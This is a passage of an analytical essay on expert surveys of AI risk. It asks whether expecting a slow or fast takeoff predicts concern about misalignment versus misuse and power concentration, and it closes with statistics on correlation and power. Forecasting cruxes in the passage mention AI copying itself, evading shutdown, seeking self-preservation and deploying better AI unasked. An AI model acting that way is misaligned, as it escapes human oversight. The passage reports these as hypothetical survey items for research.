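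The criticism most relevant to the mix of risks that researchers worry about comes from a rival survey, which asked AI researchers to describe their concerns in their own words. A member of the survey team wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that these concerns were much more varied, immediate and social than talk of extinction suggests. Portfolio reports that only 3% of respondents in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern.

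The two results are compatible. A researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and still write about job losses when asked what worries her, because she often discusses them with colleagues. People tend to answer open questions with what comes to mind first, whereas AI Impacts describes a danger and asks what they think of it. An analyst testing the prediction could therefore get different answers from the two formats even if respondents' beliefs were the same in both.

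### The fourth survey and the debate since

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10%. The organisers analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people they had invited by mistake.

The forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2047 to 2042. The median probability of extinction or a similar disaster from AI advances doubled from 5% to 10%, though the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can jump like this because people favour round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the middle respondent from one popular answer to the next. Concern about specific scenarios hardly changed, falling by a few percentage points at most for each of the five that had worried people most in 2023.

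Researchers' estimates of the risk rose, but their leading worries stayed in much the same order. Portfolio's article doesn't include the takeoff medians, so it's unclear whether researchers also came to expect a faster takeoff.

The newest answers date from October 2023, before much of the current debate about AI systems that do AI research. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and for respondents the idea was a hypothetical about a distant future. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers may well rate the intelligence explosion argument differently now, and different people may find it convincing.

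The fourth survey may also be missing the researchers whose views on this would be most informative. Portfolio notes that, according to the organisers, people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts draws its sample. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth, so a sample with too few company researchers would probably understate how many researchers expect a fast takeoff and leave fewer of them for the comparison needed to test the prediction.

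## Surveys that ask why experts disagree about AI risk

AI Impacts did not calculate whether takeoff beliefs and worries are correlated. Two smaller studies started from experts' disagreement about risk and looked for the beliefs behind it. If the expected pace of AI is one of the main differences between worried and unworried experts, it should appear in their results. Both studies mostly measured how much risk experts see, but the second also has some figures on which risks they see.

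### Tools and agents

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students and some AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge.

Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections that researchers raised in earlier interviews. The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers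 should be concerned about catastrophe.

None of the nine statements is about takeoff speed. The closest is "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which is about timelines, and 42% agreed with it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.) The paper also reports that people who see AI as a tool prefer shorter "timelines", but this refers to when they think we *should* build AGI, not when they expect it.

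The survey found that experts disagree about what kind of thing AI will be, but it can't show whether the two sides also expect different takeoff speeds. Someone could think AI will remain an obedient tool and still expect it to transform the world in a year.

The survey's other main finding was that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. One idea it asked about was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to use the same means, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

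Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 26 of the 111 respondents (23%) were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% represents about four people.

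The safety researchers may account for some of this, since they know the vocabulary and chose their jobs because they were worried. It also seems that only seven of them rated the statements, since all nine of their published average ratings are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7 rounded, for example). A fairer test would compare academics who know the ideas with academics who don't.

Field also tested which arguments experts find convincing by having each respondent read one randomly assigned passage and rate how plausible and convincing it was. Three of the four passages were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Russell's was rated highest. Because each respondent rated only one passage, the ratings don't show which threat any of them found most plausible.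 Some people may also have been rating the prose or the author's reputation. Each passage had about 22 readers, since 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

The written comments show a disagreement that the nine statements did not capture. One respondent wrote that the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI, when the real danger is slow structural harm that accumulates. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically. Respondents like these could agree both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that the risks from advanced AI are overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, since 77% agreed with the first and 43% with the second.

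### Two months of argument between sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics argue with 11 people who were worried about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The sceptics were nine "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and two experts. All 11 had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The worried group consisted of safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put that chance above 10%.

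Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median estimate was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the worried participants. After eight weeks of online discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

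The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds. For each one they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe after a "yes". The risk after a "no" then follows from

current risk = chance of yes × risk after yes + chance of no × risk after no.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it did, she would raise her estimate to 28%, so she must lower it to 15.7% if it did not. They score a question like this, which they call a crux, by how much its answer would reduce a person's uncertainty about the catastrophe on average. They compare that with the reduction from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. Alice's question would provide about 2% of that reduction,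 which was typical of the worried group's better cruxes.

Another score measured how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a worried participant. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar one, would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. For the median pair, the expected narrowing was about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, mostly because the worried participant would become less worried if the answer was no.

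Nobody forecast how several answers together would change their estimate, so everything that happens by 2030 could together close more than 5% of the gap. The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

### What news of a fast takeoff would change

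Most of the cruxes had little to do with takeoff, but two described something like the start of an intelligence explosion. One was whether the computing power needed for the best performance in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. The other was whether an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy AI software better than itself at writing AI software. A third question was whether, by 2070, the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year.

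The table gives the median answers. The last column is the expected effect on disagreement for the median pair.

| Question | Chance of yes: worried | Chance of yes: sceptics | Worried group's risk after yes / no | Sceptics' risk after yes / no | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold efficiency gain in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 1.4% smaller |
| AI writes and deploys better AI | 10% | 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% | 1.6% smaller |
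| Economic growth above 15% | 43% | 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% | 5.3% larger |

The participants did connect rapid self-improvement with danger. Nobody in either group would have become *less* worried after a "yes" to either of the first two questions. But after a hundredfold gain in one month, the median sceptic would still have put the risk at only 0.3%, about a hundredth of what the median worried participant would have said. So most of their disagreement was about something other than whether AI would suddenly improve. (These were ten-minute forecasts, and a sceptic might have imagined a clever shortcut on one benchmark.)

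The growth question divided the groups more sharply than almost any other. The worried participants put the probability of explosive growth at between 15% and 75%, and the sceptics put it at between 0.1% and 11.2%, so the two ranges didn't overlap. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten of the 22 would have raised their estimate of the risk, eight would have lowered it and four would have left it unchanged. Some thought that AI useful enough to produce such growth would also be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have found a way to control it.

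Six of the 11 worried participants thought growth that fast would make catastrophe less likely, which doesn't fit easily with a simple link between pace and worry. The question also combines timelines with takeoff, because a person could answer "no" just because they think powerful AI won't arrive before 2070.

### Powerful AI by 2100, but in charge by 2450

One comparison relates more closely to takeoff speed. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

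The sceptics apparently expected centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that runs the world. They thought robots would take longer to develop than cognitive skills, many important tasks would still need people, and societies would be slow to adopt new technology. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement: how long it will take AI to far surpass humans, whether AI would develop goals that lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

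The gap is too indirect to treat as a measure of takeoff speed. Someone might expect AI to become vastly superhuman in a week and still expect people to stay in charge because the AI obeys them. Three sceptics said that AI would never displace humans.

The groups also disagreed much less when they considered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and a large fall in wellbeing. The median chance of at least one such outcome over the next thousand years was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. But the worried group put the chance before 2100 at 35%, while the sceptics put it at 7.6%, and at 20% between 2200 and 3023. So beliefs about when things happen seem to explain a good deal of the disagreement about risk this century, though these could be beliefs about timelines, takeoff or both.

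### Which catastrophes each group expected

Unlike respondents to most of the larger surveys, the project's participants also gave separate probabilities for several outcomes by 2100, including three kinds of extinction. The table gives the medians.

| Outcome by 2100 | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
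| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in human wellbeing | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |

If we add up each group's three median extinction estimates, misuse accounts for about 3% of the worried group's total and half of the sceptics'. The sceptics even gave a higher probability than the worried group to a large fall in wellbeing from misuse. This looks much like the prediction, since the group that expected slower change gave relatively more weight to misuse and less to misalignment.

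This is still weak evidence. The medians in a column may come from different people, so their sum may not describe anyone's view. The difference between 0.01% and 0.03% is also so small that a few sceptics rounding differently could change the shares completely. None of these outcomes isolates structural risk, where the prediction is clearest.

The difference could also come from the sceptics' argument that most goals an AI might have would give it no reason to kill everyone. That argument lowers the perceived risk from misaligned AI but not from terrorists using AI, so misuse makes up a larger share of the total at any takeoff speed.

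An analyst could examine part of this person by person, because the Forecasting Research Institute's data set *adversarial-collab* contains each participant's forecasts on the cruxes under an alias. A correlation between expected growth and risk across all 22 people would be misleading. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed about risk, so almost anything that distinguishes superforecasters from safety researchers would correlate with it. Looking within each group would be better, though 11 people is very few. The crux forecasts are about the total risk of catastrophe, so they wouldn't show how anyone divided that risk among scenarios.

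The Institute has since set up a larger panel of experts, called LEAP, whose members chose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. There seems to be no published comparison of the panel's answers about pace with the same people's ratings of risk. Such a comparison would be useful but wouldn't isolate takeoff speed, since a member could choose "slow" simply because they expected advanced AI to arrive late. The question also had no "none of these" option, so "slow" had to include anyone who expected even less progress than that scenario described.

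### Other explanations for a link

If researchers who expect a slow takeoff do worry about different risks, a general outlook that affects both beliefs could explain it. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and that they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants gave such arguments more weight, and often started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has driven many others extinct.

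A belief that the world changes slowly could lead someone to expect a slow takeoff, and that expectation could make them worry less about misalignment. But distrust of theoretical arguments could also lead someone to both views independently. Someone who rejects the argument for an intelligence explosion as speculative may reject the argument for power-seeking AI for the same reason. A survey would have to measure people's attitudes to theoretical arguments to tell these cases apart.

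People may also pick up their views as a package from those they trust. For each group, the most informative question due to be answered by 2030 was whether experts like themselves had changed their minds. The worried group would have updated a lot if leading alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic wouldn't have updated at all. A newcomer who learns about AI from colleagues might adopt their views on takeoff and their favourite scenario at the same time, without inferring one from the other.

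Sceptics and worried participants differed in how much they trusted institutions. Sceptics expected governments and companies to respond to early signs of danger, and one compared humanity's response to an immune system. Worried participants cited nuclear proliferation and climate change as counterexamples. Six worried participants lowered their risk estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to the political response to AI that spring. Those three lowered their estimates at least partly because they had become more hopeful about institutions, although one also thought that a slowdown or halt in AI research had become more likely.

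Trust in governments could also hide a link between the takeoff speed researchers expect and how they weigh different risks. The prediction is that a researcher who expects a slow takeoff will give more weight to war and competition. But if she expects a slow takeoff partly because she thinks governments will keep AI under control, she may also trust them to avoid wars over it. She would then report little extra concern about structural risk, even if expecting a slow takeoff would increase that concern in someone who trusted governments less.

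Differences in familiarity with the arguments about AI risk could produce the predicted pattern by themselves. A machine-learning researcher who hasn't encountered the argument for an intelligence explosion has little reason to expect one. If she hasn't encountered instrumental convergence either, deepfakes and cyber-attacks may be the only AI dangers she knows much about. She would then appear in a survey as expecting a slow takeoff and worrying about misuse, even though she had never connected the two.

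Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The Institute's project is some evidence against this, because its sceptics read the arguments and could summarise them well, yet barely changed their estimates. But they had already kept their estimates below 1% throughout a tournament in which other participants tried to persuade them, so people who are easily persuaded by the arguments were less likely to qualify as sceptics. Familiarity might therefore matter more among ordinary machine-learning researchers than it did in this group.

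## Priorities in 2025 and 2026: 59 safety leaders and 272 AI experts

Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain much about the people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small event for leaders in the field of existential risk. In February, before they met, the organisers asked attendees how likely a catastrophe was, when AGI would arrive and where the field should put its resources. They published results from the 59 people who consented. (The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the summary, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.)

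The priority people gave misalignment varied with when they expected AGI. This looks a lot like the prediction, but it counts as evidence only if timelines are a good proxy for takeoff speed.

### What the attendees expected and wanted

The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't specify AI as the cause. One respondent found full extinction fairly hard to imagine and was thinking mostly of knock-on effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also meant different things by "disempowerment". One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

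The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The median for a 25% chance was 2030, among the 48 people who answered. Both dates are about when AGI arrives, so the three-year gap between them reflects how unsure people are of that, not how long they expect takeoff to last.

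Respondents then said whether the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each of several problems, "on the current margin". The scale ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Problem | Mean score | What the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 | 43 of 59 wanted more or much more |
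| "Better futures" work, on making the long-run future good as well as avoiding catastrophe | +0.51 | Net support for more |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 | More among those expecting AGI by 2032, substantially less among the rest |

The organisers attribute the slight lean against misalignment almost entirely to people with longer timelines. The median date was 2033, so at most 29 of the 59 leaders gave 2032 or earlier. If 29 did and they averaged +0.3, for instance, the other 30 must have averaged nearly −0.6 to bring the overall score down to −0.14.

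The organisers reported no such split for human takeover, which makes the result much harder to interpret. Members of the later group would seem to have shifted their priorities from one danger to another if they scored human takeover higher than the earlier group did, but they may just have felt less urgency about everything if they scored it lower too.

People who gave earlier dates also tended to give higher estimates of the total risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in dates would account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with only 59 people, the correlation could be due to chance.

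### When timelines can stand in for takeoff speed

Beliefs about AI timelines and takeoff speed are likely to be correlated. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most AI research has reason to expect AGI early and rapid progress afterwards, since the same feedback loop drives both. People who think the world usually changes slowly will probably expect AGI to arrive late and takeoff to be gradual.

Two earlier results loosely fit this. In the survey by Kilian and colleagues, ratings for fast takeoff had a strong negative correlation with ratings for human-level AI taking more than 40 years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of the national security professionals surveyed expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. The group therefore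 tended to expect both a short timeline and a fast takeoff, but this doesn't show that the people with the shortest timelines expected the fastest takeoffs.

Someone who expects AGI early may also expect a slower takeoff, and one reason is computing power. If researchers find the last missing idea in 2029, they may not have enough chips to run many copies of the resulting system, so progress would have to wait for new factories and power stations. If they find it in 2045, the chips may already exist, and capability could jump within weeks.

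The survey's definition of AGI includes manual work, which also weakens the link between people's AGI dates and the takeoff speed they expect. Several respondents said that including manual work pushed their dates back, one of them by one to three years. Suppose Elena expects AI to take over AI research in 2029 and become vastly superhuman within months, but thinks robots won't be able to do building work or wait on tables until 2034. Farid expects AI to improve steadily at every kind of work and to reach the 90% mark in 2034. Both answer "2034", so both end up in the group with longer timelines, though Elena expects an extremely fast takeoff. Many answers fall within a few years of the 2032 dividing line, so a shift of one to three years could move quite a few people from one group to the other.

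At least one respondent distinguished the timing of AGI from the speed of takeoff. They commented that many arguments for slower timelines, "around takeoff, rather than AGI", are about how long new capabilities take to spread through the economy. The survey asked about feasibility, not adoption, so this person could give an early date for AGI and still expect a slow transformation.

How much the timeline split reveals about takeoff depends on how the beliefs are distributed. If takeoff beliefs were the only thing that affected people's answers about misalignment, then

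gap between timeline groups = gap between takeoff groups × (share of the early group expecting a fast takeoff − share of the later group expecting one).

For example, if people who expect a fast takeoff give misalignment an average score of +0.5 and people who expect a slow one give it −0.5, the gap between the two groups is 1 point.

| Early group expecting a fast takeoff | Later group expecting a fast takeoff | Early group's score | Later group's score |
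|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 60% | 60% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 40% | 80% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Takeoff beliefs have the same effect in all three rows, but the scores split as they did at the summit in the first row, don't split in the second, and split the opposite way in the third. We can't infer that effect from the scores without knowing the first two columns.

Timelines could also affect priorities directly. If AGI will arrive in 2030, alignment research has to produce results within about four years, so extra money is most useful now. If it will arrive in 2040, companies and future researchers will do much of the work anyway, and there is more time to build institutions that could resist a takeover by humans. This reasoning doesn't depend on what happens after AGI arrives. I think it explains the split more simply than takeoff speed does, and nothing in the published results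 counts against it.

A commenter on the results asked Buck Shlegeris, a prominent safety researcher, for his median time from "weak AGI" to superintelligence, as a forecasting site defines them. Shlegeris didn't want to work through the definitions because he worried that his answer might depend substantially on "finicky details". A survey that added a takeoff question would face this problem with every respondent.

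### The same forecasters in a slow world and a rapid one

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, to forecast several harms under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Because the same people forecast under both scenarios, their answers offer another way to see whether pace matters.

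The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | 67% |
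| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Experts also thought that rapid progress would threaten democracy. Without any assumption about pace, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that there would be four or more. This fits the theory that fast progress helps people who want to seize power.

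General pessimism can distort comparisons between different people, but it can't explain the difference between the two columns here, because a pessimistic forecaster would be pessimistic in both. However, these forecasts show what effect people think pace would have, which may not be what distinguishes those who expect a slow takeoff from those who expect a fast one.

In the forecasts, experts also expected rapid progress to worsen cybercrime and authoritarian government, not just misalignment. It's unclear whether the mix of risks would change, because nobody can calculate shares by adding a probability of mass death to a sum of money lost to fraud. The question about catastrophe doesn't separate misaligned systems from wars or terrorists using AI.

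The scenarios don't isolate takeoff speed either, because a world in which AI matches the best humans in 2030 and then improves slowly for thirty years would count as "rapid".

### Who attended the summit, and what they had read

The summit survey drew several objections when its results appeared. One commenter wrote that the organisers had selected attendees heavily for agreement with one cluster of views, which he estimated made up perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He called this an "echo chamber" effect, in which organisers invite people who broadly agree, have them read memos by central members of the cluster, poll them, and then report that leaders in the field agree.

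The organiser replied that this kind of selection was fair for an event focused on existential risk. Another commenter objected that several groups outside that cluster also care about existential risk. He listed people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people at Anthropic, and researchers who study safety as a multi-agent and political problem. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

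These absences could affect the test of the prediction. MIRI is the first place to look for people who expect a fast takeoff and focus on misalignment, and researchers who study multi-agent systems and politics are obvious candidates for the opposite combination. If the summit had few of either, the survey missed many of the people whose answers would differ most, and any link between takeoff and priorities would look weaker than it is in the field as a whole.

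The selection also affects timelines. As another commenter pointed out, people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and people who worry mainly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend a summit on existential security. The latest date anyone at the summit gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2045. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, machine-learning researchers' combined forecast was 2042, under a somewhat more demanding definition. So nearly everyone in the summit's "longer timelines" group would have had short timelines by that survey's standards.

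According to the first commenter, several widely read memos by high-status people had argued for giving AI-enabled human takeover more priority, and the organisers had put them on the reading list. If so, the +0.78 score might partly measure how persuasive the reading list was.

The organiser agreed that some talks and some of the most popular memos had emphasised this risk, and that some people had answered the survey after reading those memos. But the organisers had soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos that argued for more attention to the risks from aligned AI did very well, while some that the organisers had highlighted at the start did less well. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, but didn't have complete data.

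The votes show that attendees liked the memos, but we would expect that whether the memos changed their minds or just matched what they already thought. The timing of the answers would be better evidence of whether the memos had an influence. If people who responded before the memos were available also gave human takeover about +0.8, the reading list can't explain that score. The organisers could check this if they recorded when each person finished the survey.

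### How "more" can mean "neglected"

One objection was that some attendees may have imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one. This objection matters most for the prediction, and the organiser's reply didn't address it.

Even if everyone had imagined a fixed budget, the answers wouldn't show which risks people considered largest. Suppose Grace and Hugo both want misalignment's share of the budget to match its share of the risk from AI. Grace thinks misalignment makes up 60% of the risk and believes it now gets 75% of the budget, so she answers "less". Hugo thinks it makes up 30% of the risk and believes it gets 20% of the budget, so he answers "more". Hugo has the higher score on the summit's scale, though Grace thinks misalignment makes up twice as much of the risk. Their answers could also differ only because they disagree about how much the field currently spends on misalignment.

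Some respondents reasoned along these lines in their comments. One wanted less attention to bioterrorism, because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more to authoritarian states, because those agencies were a likely source of that danger. Another asked for more on human takeover, partly because politicians and the public would find it easier to understand. In these comments, neither respondent ranked the risks by size.

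Respondents also chose up to three of 14 fields of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered. Policy work can also aim to prevent misalignment, so this ranking doesn't necessarily show a move away from that concern. For example, one respondent wanted much more spent on slowing or pausing AI development, and a pause would give researchers more time to solve alignment.

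Some attendees also disagreed about how well alignment research was going. In their memos, some argued that the problem could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned in ways that would be an existential danger in more capable systems. Someone in the first group might want less spent on misalignment whatever takeoff speed they expect.

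### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues comes closer to measuring the size of each risk. The researchers recruited experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 who took part, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

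The experts could also read one another's anonymous comments before revising their ratings in the second and third rounds. The 24 risks ranged from toxic content and loss of privacy to misalignment. They came from a taxonomy that Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, and colleagues had built from 74 earlier frameworks.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments carried on as usual. It also shows how much experts thought "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

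| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic measures | Experts in this area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI "race" | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 71 |

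The differences in severity are tiny, so the order of the five means very little. Misalignment wasn't one of the five, but its estimated chance of catastrophe was about 17%, almost the same as for competitive dynamics.

"Catastrophe" included much milder events here than in the summit survey. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough, as were more than a million deaths. One expert calculated that if a million software engineers lost jobs paying $100,000 a year, the lost wages would reach the financial threshold within a year, even if AI was making society better off overall. A high rating therefore doesn't show that an expert considered the risk existential.

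The experts also rated severity only for areas in which they claimed expertise. The 68 people who rated competitive dynamics only partly overlapped with the 125 who had expertise in misalignment. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, each score partly reflects who chose to work on it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They don't compare technical experts with governance experts on the same risk, or experts who expect rapid progress with those who don't.

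One question went to all the experts, who chose from the full list up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. If they had each picked three at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks got 26.8%, power centralization 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation and influence 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality got 21.6% each. Competitive dynamics wasn't in the top five, despite its high severity score.

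### What the ratings can show without a takeoff question

Both surveys found a lot of concern about concentrated power, but their categories differed. The summit's category was AI-enabled human takeover, with a permanent authoritarian state as the example. The Delphi category also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One expert justified a high rating by noting that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, most of them now AI companies, made up 38% of the index. Someone could share this concern about monopoly without expecting anybody to seize a government.

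The "dangerous capabilities" category also makes it hard to separate concern about misalignment from concern about misuse. It covers skills such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. An expert who became less worried about misaligned AI and more worried about terrorists could still give the category the same rating.

The Delphi experts thought pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from about 17% to 9% for misalignment and from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics. The estimate for power centralization fell less, from 18% to 11%. Several experts thought that power centralization reinforces itself, because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it. Together, these estimates don't clearly support the argument that the extra time in a slow takeoff would reduce misalignment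 much more than structural risks.

So if a slow takeoff mainly means more time for sensible measures, racing and misalignment might make up a smaller share of the risk, and concentrated power a larger share. This is only suggestive, because different people rated each risk and nobody specified the measures. The experts were also imagining what governments and companies could do by 2030, not during a takeoff.

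The five-year limit is another problem, for the same reason as the thirty-year limit in AI Impacts' survey. An expert who expects a gradual takeoff and fears that a misaligned system will seize power in 2038 could rate misalignment low only because 2038 falls outside the five years.

One expert reported two worries that, according to the prediction, different people should hold. The expert's top concerns included loss of human agency, a gradual, multipolar danger in which society might come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could understand or turn off. The same expert also chose misalignment, "for classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons".

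Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so an analyst could check how often experts chose such combinations and which risks they tended to choose together. If experts who chose misalignment rarely chose power centralization or competitive dynamics, that would at least suggest two outlooks that takeoff beliefs might explain. For ratings that experts could revise, the first-round answers would be best to use, because by the later rounds the experts had seen the group's answers and may have moved towards them, which would hide some of the disagreement the prediction is about.

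## What samples of this size can show

Even with each person's answers about both takeoff and risks, a sample this small could give a correlation far from the true one. An accurate correlation could also have causes other than takeoff beliefs.

If expecting a slower takeoff had a correlation of 0.2 with giving more weight to structural risk, about 56% of people in the slower half on the takeoff question would be in the upper half on structural risk, compared with 44% of everyone else. With a correlation of 0.4, the figures would be about 63% and 37%.

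### The margin of error with 59 people

Among the 59 safety leaders polled in February 2026, later AGI dates had a correlation of −0.25 with estimates of total risk. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true figure could plausibly be from this. Correlations can't go below −1 or above +1, which makes errors lopsided near the ends of the scale, so the usual method first converts the correlation r with a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

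z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

On the new scale the errors are roughly symmetrical, and their typical size (the standard error) depends only on the number of people n:

standard error = 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For r = −0.25, Fisher's z is −0.255. With 59 people, the standard error is 1 ÷ √56, or 0.134. The 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is −0.517 to +0.007 in z, or about −0.48 to +0.01 as a correlation.

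So people who gave later dates might see much less risk, or the two beliefs might be unrelated. The calculation also assumes that answers are roughly bell-shaped, but the leaders' risk estimates had a long tail of high numbers, so a few people could have moved the correlation a good deal.

### The smallest link each survey could detect

Researchers often plan for 80% power, which means that if a link of a given size exists, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result. At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest link that meets this standard is

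z = 2.80 ÷ √(n − 3),

converted back to a correlation. (The 2.80 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power.) Several of the surveys in the table had no takeoff question, so their rows show what they could have detected if they had asked one.

| Survey | People | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Either side of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate | 11 | 0.76 |
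| Bensinger's 2021 survey | 44 | 0.41 |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 59 | 0.36 |
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | 75 | 0.32 |
| Kilian and colleagues, likelihood form | 79 | 0.31 |
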